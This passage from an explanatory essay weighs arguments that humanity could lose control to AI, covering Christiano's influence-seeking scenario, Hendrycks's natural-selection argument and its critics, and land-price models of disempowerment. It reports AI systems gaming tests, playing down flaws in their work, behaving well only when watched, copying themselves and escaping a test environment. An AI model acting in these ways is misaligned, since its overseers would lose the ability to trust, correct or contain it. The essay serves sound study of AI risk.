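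Part I doesn't depend on a loss of economic relevance either. The woman with the malaria project could be working full time, at a good wage, for an employer who needed her. The argument does require that people be unable to judge results, which is a cause of their loss of control. Shah therefore expected people to solve Part I by default, since they could use capable AI to improve their own reasoning. But helping people find out what is true is one of the hard goals in Christiano's table, so this solution works only if developers can train AI to give that help rather than just appear to give it.

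### Prosperity as an optimised proxy

Christiano expects some countries to try to slow down, and to fall behind economically and militarily. He adds that one of the easily measured goals AI systems will pursue is to "appear to be prosperous." This challenges skeptics who point to rising living standards, because if AI systems work to raise GDP, reported life satisfaction and health statistics, these figures should rise whether the world is going well or people are losing control.

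Rising living standards do not answer Part I, though the reason changes over time. Early on, people's gains are real, but they do not show that people can still steer society. Later, the figures might keep improving after people's lives had stopped improving, as New York's crime figures improved more than safety on its streets did. The figures would then be poor evidence of welfare as well as of control.

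In reply to comments, Christiano explained what he meant by things still looking fine. He thinks developers can probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by training them to produce outcomes that people approve of when they watch them on video. Those videos would still be acceptable when society had gone badly wrong. Checking whether robots were hurting anyone would not reveal the problem, because seeing it would require understanding facts too complicated for people.

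But this challenge to the evidence applies only to figures that AI systems have both a reason and the ability to distort, so it doesn't cast doubt on the growth of the past two centuries. Some parts of welfare are also hard to fake. People know whether they are hungry and whether their children are alive, and a survey that asks households about burglaries can expose a police force that hides them. To convince nearly everyone of prosperity that didn't exist, AI systems would have to distort people's beliefs about their own lives as well as official statistics.

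The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute. If bad economic news counts as a sign of trouble and good news as a sign of manipulation, no news could count against Part I. To avoid this, its defenders have to say which independent checks they would trust. Christiano's claim that the early gains are real helps, because it means he does not dismiss all good news.

The period of real gains might also be short. Christiano accepted in the comments that the post's mention of spreading through the stars was misleading about the timing, and that robots would take over soon after people lost the ability to steer, perhaps within about a year. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI, doubted that the intermediate world would be stable. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would use them to align later systems better and undo the damage, but that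 if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. On either account, a long run of good years before that loss would be weak evidence about what came next.

### Would people notice and stop?

A critique of Part I, written around the end of the 2010s, began with a story about George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm efficiently finds the best solution to many kinds of planning problem. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he chose a common-sense diet. The critic argued that people try a new tool on everything, notice where it fails and stop using it there, so computers did not make anyone forget about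 love or justice, even though neither can be computed.

Defenders replied that Dantzig's algorithm only gave advice, which he was free to ignore, and made obvious mistakes, whereas Part I concerns systems that act for themselves and make subtle ones. One defender thought Part I would apply only once AI was responsible for more than about 90% of the economy, so earlier software offered no real precedent.

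*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an example of a mistake that testing misses. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion power generator. The generator works, and that person publishes the plans. The AI would have told anyone who asked that the design could easily be turned into a bomb, but nobody thought to ask. People eventually discover the danger, but only after the plans have spread too far to be withdrawn. The dispute over Part I is therefore partly about whether people would notice a failure while they could still correct it.

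The critic also objected that machine learning was already in wide use and there was no particular sign of Part I. Defenders cited biased algorithms as an example, since nobody has a good measure of fairness. They also cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that social media algorithms make users' views more extreme because extreme users click more predictably, which others have disputed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had asked whether *What failure looks like* was just describing what was already happening. These differing reactions suggest that the early stages of Part I are hard to tell apart from ordinary bad institutions. Christiano makes a similar point when he compares them to corporate lobbying.

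Another question is why AI's trouble with hard-to-measure goals should matter more than its other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data or its poor grasp of causes. A defender answered that progress would probably fix those other weaknesses, and that getting AI to do what people mean was the problem most likely to remain unsolved. Tobias Baumann, another commenter, thought even this weakness was specific to current methods, since a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that it was not a necessary feature of AI, but thought overcoming it would in some sense require solving alignment.

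The simplest version of Part I looks less convincing than it did in 2019. Language models can follow a request to make a letter kinder, even though nobody has written a formula for kindness. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and a rating measures whether an answer looked good to the rater. So Part I remains a concern for work that people cannot easily judge, such as investment strategy or the effects of a law.

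### Persuasion and power

Part II is about systems that seek "influence", a word that has caused much confusion. Dylan Matthews, summarising the post for Vox, took it to mean influence over people. On this reading, AI systems learn to persuade because persuasion is useful, as it is for a startup founder who needs to win over investors. The danger is then that the world fills with very persuasive machines.

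Shulman objected in the post's comments that Christiano used "influence-seeking" for patterns that tend to grow in power and numbers, as a weed does when it spreads across a field. Christiano's own examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns can grow by persuading people, but also by earning money, copying themselves or using force. This is why Shulman expected influence-seeking AI systems to end up commanding military force.

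Christiano agreed that the Vox article had made this mistake and that his wording probably encouraged it. He still preferred "influence" to "power" because he thought "power" was more likely to lead to arguments about what power is. He regarded control of the military as a central example of influence, but he expected people to lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways for things to go wrong than a war.

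If the danger were persuasion, people could protect themselves by being more skeptical or by refusing to talk to AI systems. Those defenses wouldn't do much against a system that ran the power grid or commanded drones. Persuasion fits more naturally in Part I, where advisers manipulate investors and companies manipulate customers, though there may be no system trying to expand its influence.

### How influence-seeking could end human control

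Machine learning searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and refines those that score well. Some policies may do good work because they pursue the goal their developers intended. Others may do good work because it brings them more use, resources and trust, which help them expand. Training rewards both kinds, so it does not by itself remove the second.

Christiano said he was mostly worried about selection during training, which could favour a policy that sought influence even if influence was no use for the assigned task. He was replying to a commenter who had raised the more familiar idea that a system will seek power as a means to whatever goal its developers set. He thinks his concern also applies when engineers adjust an automated company by trial and error, which makes it similar to Hendrycks's argument about competition.

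Christiano said he did not know how common influence-seeking policies would be. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is narrow, so influence-seeking policies may outnumber the intended ones. But training changes policies gradually, and it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough to gain from seeking influence. Kulveit suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might also take more computation, in which case training for efficiency would partly suppress it. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

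Selecting AI systems that seem trustworthy does not solve the problem, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Checkers can reliably suppress influence-seeking only if they understand more than the systems they check. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the checking must be automated, and the automated checkers may also seek influence.

At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful, since that is how they would gain influence. Occasionally one might fail seriously. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. But if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act. Meanwhile, people would depend on more and more automated systems, until they could no longer recover if many failed at once.

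Christiano describes a loss of control through what he calls a correlated automation failure. It would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would stop behaving as intended, and the disruption would put others in conditions their training had not covered, causing more to fail. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more by competing for control of what was left than by continuing to cooperate. Frightened people would also make mistakes, and would be left with powerful systems they could not get rid of.

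Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned the last steps. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other and make one less likely. He compared them to world leaders, who could in principle all launch coups on the same day but don't. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that such things can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. He thought today's leaders refrain mainly because they would gain little from a coup. Ngo accepted that systems might eventually find a catastrophe worthwhile, but remained unsure. When he returned to the post later, he found its account of the failure too vague for him to tell what the automated systems would be doing, or whether they would need to control armies for the damage to be permanent.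 He lowered his confidence in the scenario as a result.

That criticism seems fair. The first half of Part II gives a clear reason why training might fail to remove influence-seeking policies. The second half depends on how many systems have such policies, whether they fail together, and whether others would stop them. Christiano offers little evidence about any of these.

In Part II, people lose control outright and probably lose much of their welfare too, since Christiano expects obvious destruction and later called even that an understatement. But the loss of control does not depend on the destruction. He also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. Their attempts to respond fail in the same way. Even the violent version differs from an ordinary disaster, in his view, because influence-seeking systems remain in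 charge afterwards. A disaster that did equal damage but left people able to rebuild and govern themselves would not be the failure he describes.

The conclusion of Part II therefore still stands without the welfare loss, as does that of Part I. A sudden collapse in living standards would be a likely sign that the scenario in Part II had happened, but no such collapse is expected in the early stages of Part I. Good living standards beforehand would show very little in either case, because influence-seeking systems would still be making themselves useful.

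### Evidence from current systems

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on their tasks. For example, they write the expected answers to a program's tests directly into the program, or play down problems with their work.

This behaviour supports the starting point of Part I, that AI systems often pursue a score at the expense of what the score is meant to measure. But testers can find only the cheating they recognise, and Part I is about work whose quality people can't judge. Cheating on a test also doesn't show that society is becoming harder to steer.

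Redwood also explains how the gaming of tasks could develop into something more dangerous. It calls the behaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a "fitness-seeker", a system that mainly wants to do well in training and evaluation. (The post describes its analysis as speculative.)

A fitness-seeker is safer in several ways than a system that wants to run the world. It may want only a high score on its current task, which people can easily give it. One instance has little reason to help another, and might even report it for a reward. Fitness-seekers also tend to get caught, because many of them have to act before a better opportunity comes.

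Redwood's "deployment influence-seeker", which wants to be the system that people keep using, is the type closest to Christiano's influence-seeking pattern. Such a system has a reason to care about its reputation beyond the current task. Redwood treats it as one possible kind of fitness-seeker, and says that even its goal is not clearly ambitious enough to motivate disempowering humanity. But Redwood also warns that modest motives may be unstable, since one instance could adopt a larger goal and pass it on to others, and that sufficiently capable fitness-seekers might take control simply to guarantee their rewards.

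In the near term, Redwood is more worried about "Potemkin work". AI systems that aim only to do well on what people can check might produce safety research that looks excellent but is wrong. This would be a small-scale version of the failure in Part I, and it would affect the people responsible for preventing the larger one. However, bad work doesn't prove a fitness-seeking motive. Redwood notes that a system may do poorly on hard-to-check tasks because its training gave it little useful feedback on them.

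There is much less evidence for lasting influence-seeking. As an example of a trait spreading between instances, Redwood cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. Redwood treats this as a character trait that arose by chance and spread by imitation.

A trait that multiplies in this way is a little closer to Part II than cheating on a test, because Christiano worries about patterns that expand. But Redwood offers the episode as an example of unstable character, not of a system that sought power. If Christiano is right about training, an influence-seeking system would score as well as a trustworthy one, so good test results can't rule out influence-seeking.

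## The argument from natural selection among AIs

Selection among AI systems continues after training ends. Firms keep the systems that make money and drop the rest, and developers copy whatever sells. Christiano's influence-seeking patterns arise mainly within one developer's training runs, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with the population of AI systems in use. He argues that competition will fill that population with systems that spread at people's expense, even if many developers build theirs responsibly.

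### Evolution without genes

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks thinks web browsers meet them. Browsers differ, each version builds on earlier ones, and users switched to those with features such as tabs and pop-up blockers. Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft had used its monopoly to protect it, and its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

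AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection in much the same way. Their traits can be retained without reproduction, as when a company imitates a rival's product.

But the browser example also shows that something can meet these conditions without being a threat. Chrome spread because people liked it, and nobody lost control of anything. Hendrycks accepts that many things that evolve in this sense pose no threat, but he thinks AI is different because AI systems can act for themselves, could eventually exist without people, and compete with people for the same roles.

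The selection comes from competition between firms and between armed forces. Hendrycks describes a company whose AI has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions. The company finds it more efficient just to ask for a new campaign, and may later give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rivals that keep checking every decision fall behind. In his military example, commanders are certain to lose a war if the enemy gives its AI systems autonomy and they don't, but granting autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of the systems. They may well take that risk. If both sides do, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%.

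### Selfish behaviour without a motive

Hendrycks calls the traits that competition favours "selfish", in a technical sense. A male lion that kills cubs fathered by a rival will have more cubs of his own, so the behaviour spreads even though lions don't intend to spread it. An AI system is selfish in this sense if its behaviour tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, even if it has no such aim or no desires at all.

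Suppose a firm uses two equally good AI systems. It can switch the first off in a minute, but the second runs payroll, deliveries and customer accounts. When the firm next replaces its software, it will probably drop the first and keep the second. Hendrycks expects loose constraints to spread for a similar reason. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will do worse whenever breaking the law gives an advantage.

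Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to include an AI system that automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if the system has no concept of a human being. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes selfish traits as ones that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". This definition includes a loss to humans, so anyone who adopts it still has to show that competition favours such traits over ones that people merely find useful.

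### A worked example

Suppose 1% of AI systems have weak constraints, 99% have strong ones, and the weakly constrained systems leave 5% more copies per generation. The ratio of weakly to strongly constrained systems starts at 1/99 and is multiplied by 1.05 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.05^*n* / 99. The two kinds are equally common when 1.05^*n* = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations.

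| Generation | Share of AI systems with weak constraints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 75 | 28% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 125 | 82% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 188 | 99% |

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If firms replaced their systems every month, 94 generations would take nearly eight years. If AI systems revised themselves every hour, 94 generations would take nearly four days, and Hendrycks thinks revisions could eventually come much faster.

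The result is fragile, however, because it assumes that every copy of a weakly constrained system also has weak constraints. If developers found and repaired 5% of these systems in each generation, the systems' growth factor while they were rare would be 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975, and the systems would slowly die out. If weak constraints gave a 50% advantage, developers would have to repair more than a third of the systems in each generation to make them die out. The outcome depends on how large an advantage weak constraints give and how often developers can find and repair the systems that have them, and Hendrycks estimates neither.

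### From shares among AIs to a loss for people

The calculation tracks only what share of AI systems have weak constraints. By generation 188 almost all of them do, but this does not show what people own, how they live or whether they can turn the systems off. Weakly constrained systems could replace the others while people still gave all the orders. To conclude that people lose anything, the argument needs a further premise, which Hendrycks supports with points about delegation, fitness and intelligence.

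He expects that as companies delegate more decisions, AI systems will run the projects that develop new AI, and people will lose influence over what the next generation is like. Programming has already moved far in this direction. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor autonomously. Companies can usually take back work they delegate, so delegation becomes a lasting loss of control only if something prevents people from reversing it.

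Hendrycks also compares the fitness of AIs and humans. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might do the equivalent of 11 days of thinking for every second a person thinks. It could also copy itself at will, while people take nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise one. These advantages support the prediction that AI systems will take over human work. But being better at a task is different from being fitter. A racehorse can outrun its owner, but the owner still decides whether it breeds. People and AI systems are also not variants within one population, as the weakly and strongly constrained systems are. The comparison explains why people might lose their economic relevance, but it doesn't show whether they would lose control.

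In a passage headed "Intelligence Undermines Control", Hendrycks argues that tigers and gorillas depend on people for their survival because people are more intelligent, and that AI systems more intelligent than people could foresee and defeat attempts to contain them. This would explain why people could not take back what they had delegated. But the argument applies mainly to systems that plan against people, and Hendrycks himself says the problem becomes especially hazardous if AIs *intend* to act selfishly. Intent therefore becomes important when the argument turns to human control, although his definition of selfishness did not require it. The analogy is also imperfect because people can design AI systems, test them and discard the ones they dislike, which gorillas could not do with humans.

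The entangled payroll system links selection among AIs to human loss of control more firmly, without assuming any motive. Suppose the trait with the 5% advantage is being hard to switch off. After 94 generations, half of all AI systems would be hard to switch off. The spread of such a trait is itself a loss of human control, so the argument needs no separate premise about intelligence or hostility.

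### The loss that Hendrycks asserts

Hendrycks concludes that humanity could lose control of its future and become "a displaced, second-class species". By the removal test, this conclusion does not depend on anyone becoming poorer. He describes a comfortable version, based on the film *WALL-E*, in which machines bring people whatever they want and people become too feeble to manage without them. People lose effective control even though the AI systems only do as they are told. The loss he asserts is therefore one of control, over both the future and the next generation of AIs, and any fall in welfare is a later effect.

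In this argument, AI systems might drive people extinct through indifference, much as people endanger gorillas. Most people don't want to harm gorillas, but what gorillas need conflicts with what people are trying to do. For AI systems to endanger people in the same way, their goals would have to conflict with something people need to live, and Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't imply such a conflict.

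Selection among AI systems does not depend on living standards. A system's fitness depends on how widely it spreads, and firms and users often adopt systems because they are useful, so people might well get richer while selection continued. Cheaper goods and better medicine would not show that people could still decide what kind of AI came next.

Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that selection already favours AIs over humans. He also treats people's loss of economic relevance as a cause of conflict, since he expects AI systems to have little reason to cooperate with people who can offer them nothing. If people stayed useful, that reason to expect conflict would disappear, but AI systems that were hard to switch off could still spread.

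Loss of control may depend less on AIs being selfish than it seems. Estep doubts that AI development has much of what natural selection usually involves, such as large populations, reproduction and differential survival, but still expects people to lose control. In Estep's account, the people in charge of AI systems have their own reasons to protect them, improve them and acquire computing power and energy for them. In doing so, they gradually hand over decisions to systems that have no final goal of their own. If Estep is right, delegation could be enough to cause the loss of control, and selection would mainly help explain why people could not reverse it.

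### Breeders and dogs

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which AI systems get copied. GPT-4, for example, did not give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have often favoured gentle and obedient ones, and have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal meaning of "natural selection" to show that AI systems evolve, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing.

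Hendrycks anticipated the point in an appendix. He finds the distinction between natural and artificial selection unhelpful because people under competitive pressure do not select what they would ideally want. He thinks one can easily call it natural selection when a developer selects an AI to be more competitive.

This reply works for some constraints but not others. A firm under competitive pressure may well want an AI that breaks the law without getting caught, and Boudry and Friederich agree that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. But the firm still wants the AI to obey it, so competition gives it a reason to weaken the constraints that protect outsiders and strengthen the ones that keep the AI obedient. Hendrycks's argument therefore better supports the claim that AI systems will harm third parties than the claim that no human will control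 them.

To show that owners lose control as well, Hendrycks needs traits that firms dislike but fail to remove. Deception might be one. Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests, and he thinks an AI system could likewise behave well only while testers were watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides selfish aims must already have them, so the explanation may be circular. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need each generation to become slightly more selfish without developers responding. The charge of circularity seems too strong, because natural selection explains only why a trait spreads, not how it first arises. Their demand for a gradual build-up is fair, but they acknowledge that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without one.

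It is more plausible that selection would favor AIs that are hard to switch off than AIs that deceive, because what makes a system hard to remove can also make it useful to firms. A system that handles both payroll and deliveries is more useful than one that handles only payroll, but it is also harder to remove. A manager could choose it for its usefulness without wanting to be locked in.

### Breeding for intelligence

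The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

They also think breeding is riskier with AI than with animals. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farmers have selected livestock for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive people and escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, far beyond any grandmaster, without making them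 harder to control. This shows that ability does not automatically bring a desire to escape. It is less reassuring about whether an AI would be able to escape, because a chess program is good only at chess, while an AI that writes software already has some of the skills it would need.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts this but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia, knowing nothing about genes. But a capable AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what behaviour its testers are looking for and fake it.

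Breeding also becomes harder to oversee when there are many breeders. Once a developer publishes a model's internal parameters, making it open-weight, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, said this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of separate breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that AI breeders' differing tastes make all AI systems less likely to end up with the same selfish character. Some people will breed AI for fraud or addictiveness, but Boudry attributes the resulting harm to human intentions, as with cigarettes.

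The comparison with domestication is a good answer to the claim that blind selection is already at work, but it is less reassuring for most people. Domestication keeps control with whoever does the breeding, which may be a government, a company or a criminal. Most people could still lose their influence to AI systems that served their owners perfectly.

### Customers and the law

Buyers and regulators also influence which products succeed. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer despite fierce competition among airlines, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Hendrycks also cites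 aviation as a model for AI regulation, noting that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. The two also differ in who suffers from a failure. Airline passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to prefer a safe airline. When an AI system deceives a regulator or steals a competitor's secrets, its customer benefits. Customers will reward systems that obey them, but protecting everyone else falls largely to the law. Patchy enforcement could make matters worse by removing the systems that get caught and leaving those that don't, much as the overuse of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria.

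AI development so far partly fits both sides' predictions. Hendrycks observes that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but understand much less of what happens inside today's systems. Developers gave up that transparency to get better performance. But Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong incentives to improve alignment, and that newer models do better on alignment tests. Both developments make sense if customers notice a system disobeying them more readily than they notice that its workings are hard to understand.

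### Could selection favour cooperation?

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats feed blood to hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without reproducing. Hendrycks reviews the main mechanisms proposed to explain such cooperation and doubts that any of them would make AI systems kind to people.

With reciprocity, each party helps the other because it expects something back. Hendrycks thinks this would stop once AI systems had little to gain from people, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely related the two are, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. AI systems are much more closely related to each other than to people, so kin selection would lead them to favour their own kind. Groups that cooperate may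 also outcompete groups that do not, but if human members slowed mixed groups down, groups made up only of AIs would do better still.

More intelligent systems might also become more moral, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, AI systems choose to act on them, and doing so is good for humans. An AI could conclude, for instance, that it ought to maximise pleasure and that digital minds would produce more of it than people do. He thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all of these assumptions.

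These doubts are reasonable for a world in which AI systems need nothing from people. At present, though, people own the computers and power stations and can stop running a system they dislike, so AI systems gain a great deal by cooperating. Reciprocity should keep working as long as that is true. Its breakdown could make a loss of control worse or harder to reverse, but it cannot explain how people lose control in the first place.

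### If AI escapes its breeders

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger could be grave if advanced AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They say that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but that the behaviour could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

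Such cases show that AI systems can get past barriers. For natural selection to take over, escaped copies would also have to survive, vary and pass on whatever helped them survive. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to justify special controls.

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, and thinks they would be very hard to eradicate because the ones best at hiding would survive each attempt. But Boudry compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have kept under control for decades, and expects obedient AI systems to help find and remove them. The comparison is encouraging only if the obedient systems stay obedient and are at least as capable as the feral ones.

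AI could also leave human control in a more orderly way, by designing its own successors. Because the AI systems would plan their own evolution, Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection either, and they see no reason to expect such planning to favour selfishness. They may be right about the resulting AI's character, but people would no longer choose the traits of the next generation, and so would have lost control of it, as Hendrycks predicts.

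## Whether losing influence makes people worse off

People who have no say over which AI systems come next could still live well under them. Anyone who predicts that losing influence will lead to poverty or extinction must therefore also assume that people who can't affect what happens will sooner or later lose the things they need. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this assumption when they move from relative to absolute disempowerment, and other writers make it their central claim.

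### A Malthusian race with machines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz show how human labour's share of income could fall towards zero without leaving workers poorer. In their basic model, output is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour. Adding a machine worker lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing labour loses. But higher returns attract investment, and if capital grows as fast as the machine workforce, wages recover to their earlier level.

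This result doesn't hold if production needs land. The supply of land is fixed, so a growing machine workforce pushes up its price, real wages fall, and landowners take all the gains. Workers can lose out even if production needs no land, because they still need somewhere to live. Rich owners may take the homes near the city centre, leaving workers to live further out and spend more of their day commuting.

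Korinek and Stiglitz then suppose that advanced AI systems earn and spend for themselves and that people can't own them. They compare the result to the world Thomas Malthus described in 1798, in which scarce resources limit how many people can survive. AI systems turn energy and silicon into more AI systems, much as people turn food and housing into more people. The human process has hardly improved, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

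At first, AI systems mostly need resources that people have little use for, such as silicon, and humanity gains from trading with them. Later they compete for land and energy, which most people can no longer afford. Korinek and Stiglitz think the population could then shrink without starvation, as parents decide they can't give enough children the space, education and prospects they want for them. Humanity could die out this way even if every generation had enough to eat.

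Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also treats land and energy as the long-run constraint. It gives a rough guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It adds that this is a forecast of wages, not welfare, since people could live well on other income.

### The price of land

In the earlier example of two growing pools of wealth, people became 2.7 times richer over 50 years while total wealth grew about 93-fold. Suppose people and AI systems all spend the same fraction *s* of their wealth on a fixed quantity of land *L*. If total wealth is *W*, the price of land is *sW*/*L*. A person with wealth *w* spends *sw* and gets *L* × *w*/*W*, so the land they can afford depends only on their share of total wealth.

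Land therefore becomes 93 times more expensive, and each person can afford 2.7/93, or about 3%, of the land they could before. They can still buy 2.7 times as much of anything whose price has not changed, and far more of anything that has become cheaper.

A loss that large could threaten people's food supply. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, and 3% of that is 180 square metres. Even if all of it could grow wheat, it would produce about 60 kilograms a year at today's average yields, or roughly a quarter of the calories a person needs.

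The result depends heavily on how much AI systems spend on land. The next table varies the fraction they spend on it and keeps the growth in wealth the same.

| Fraction of wealth AI systems spend on land, compared with people | Rise in the price of land | Land each person can afford, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 93-fold | 3% |
| Half | 48-fold | 6% |
| A tenth | 12-fold | 23% |
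| A hundredth | 3.6-fold | 75% |
| None | 2.7-fold | 100% |

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that a large and growing number of goods may stay in limited supply. If so, AI systems might spread their wealth across many scarce goods and spend relatively little of it on land. Hungry people would also spend a larger fraction of their wealth on food. But land could become even more expensive than the example assumes. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, land's share of income will rise as those inputs become plentiful.

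The supply of useful land isn't completely fixed. People can build upwards or grow food indoors, and data centres can go in deserts where nobody farms. Energy is much less scarce than land, since humanity uses only about 0.01% of what the Earth receives from the sun.

The example also assumes that people don't own land. Someone who owns a house and a field can keep using them whatever the price, and will grow rich on paper as the price rises. So the 2.7-fold rise in wealth applies to people who own little land, such as tenants.

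Technology seems to have raised land prices already. In the World Economic Forum's *The surprising link between technology and the price of land* (2014), the former British financial regulator Adair Turner observes that much of the growth in rich countries' wealth over the previous 40 years came from property, mainly urban land. He explains that people put a high value on what an economy based on information technology cannot create. Living standards rose over the same period, but people were bidding for land against other people, and many households owned the homes that were rising in price.

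Korinek and Stiglitz propose using this protection deliberately. Since people start out owning most of the land, a law could forbid them to sell it to AI systems, creating a kind of human "reservation". They think a ban may be necessary because people may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. Since energy gets used up, they suggest giving people permanent rights to a supply of it or to an income that rises with its price.

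A government could also tax land and share out the money. The tax would not reduce the supply of land, so in principle it could leave everyone better off. But people would need enough political influence to get the tax passed and keep it in place.

### Firms with no reason to protect people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, besides being outbid for goods, people might find that firms no longer cater to them. If human customers account for only a small share of spending, firms may stop maintaining the supply chains that provide resource-intensive goods for people. Prices would rise first, and some necessities might later disappear from sale, even while entertainment in virtual worlds stayed abundant.

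A small share of spending does not, however, lead to neglect by itself. Iceland accounts for a tiny fraction of world spending, but drug companies still sell medicines there because it is profitable. In the land example, people have 2.7 times as much money to spend at the baker's as before. The baker would go out of business only if land and energy prices made bread too expensive, or if the bakery depended on roads and power lines that had been worth maintaining only for other customers.

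Firms can also harm people who are not their customers. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, and Stuart Russell tell a story about a "production web" in *TASRA* (2023), their classification of large-scale risks from AI. Managers adopt software that recommends business decisions, and then let it run their companies. Firms that keep human workers fall behind. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and average quality of life improves in almost every country.

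Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they can negotiate faster. Eventually those in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need. They pursue profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

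By the time the answer is clear, people rely on these companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies deplete farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. In the best ending, people shut the web down but face decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise.

Critch and Russell attribute the outcome to the companies having "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". People lose their economic relevance as both workers and customers, and then lose control. But the story is a warning about welfare and survival. The harm it describes would not have happened if people had stayed healthy and safe, even if nobody could direct the companies.

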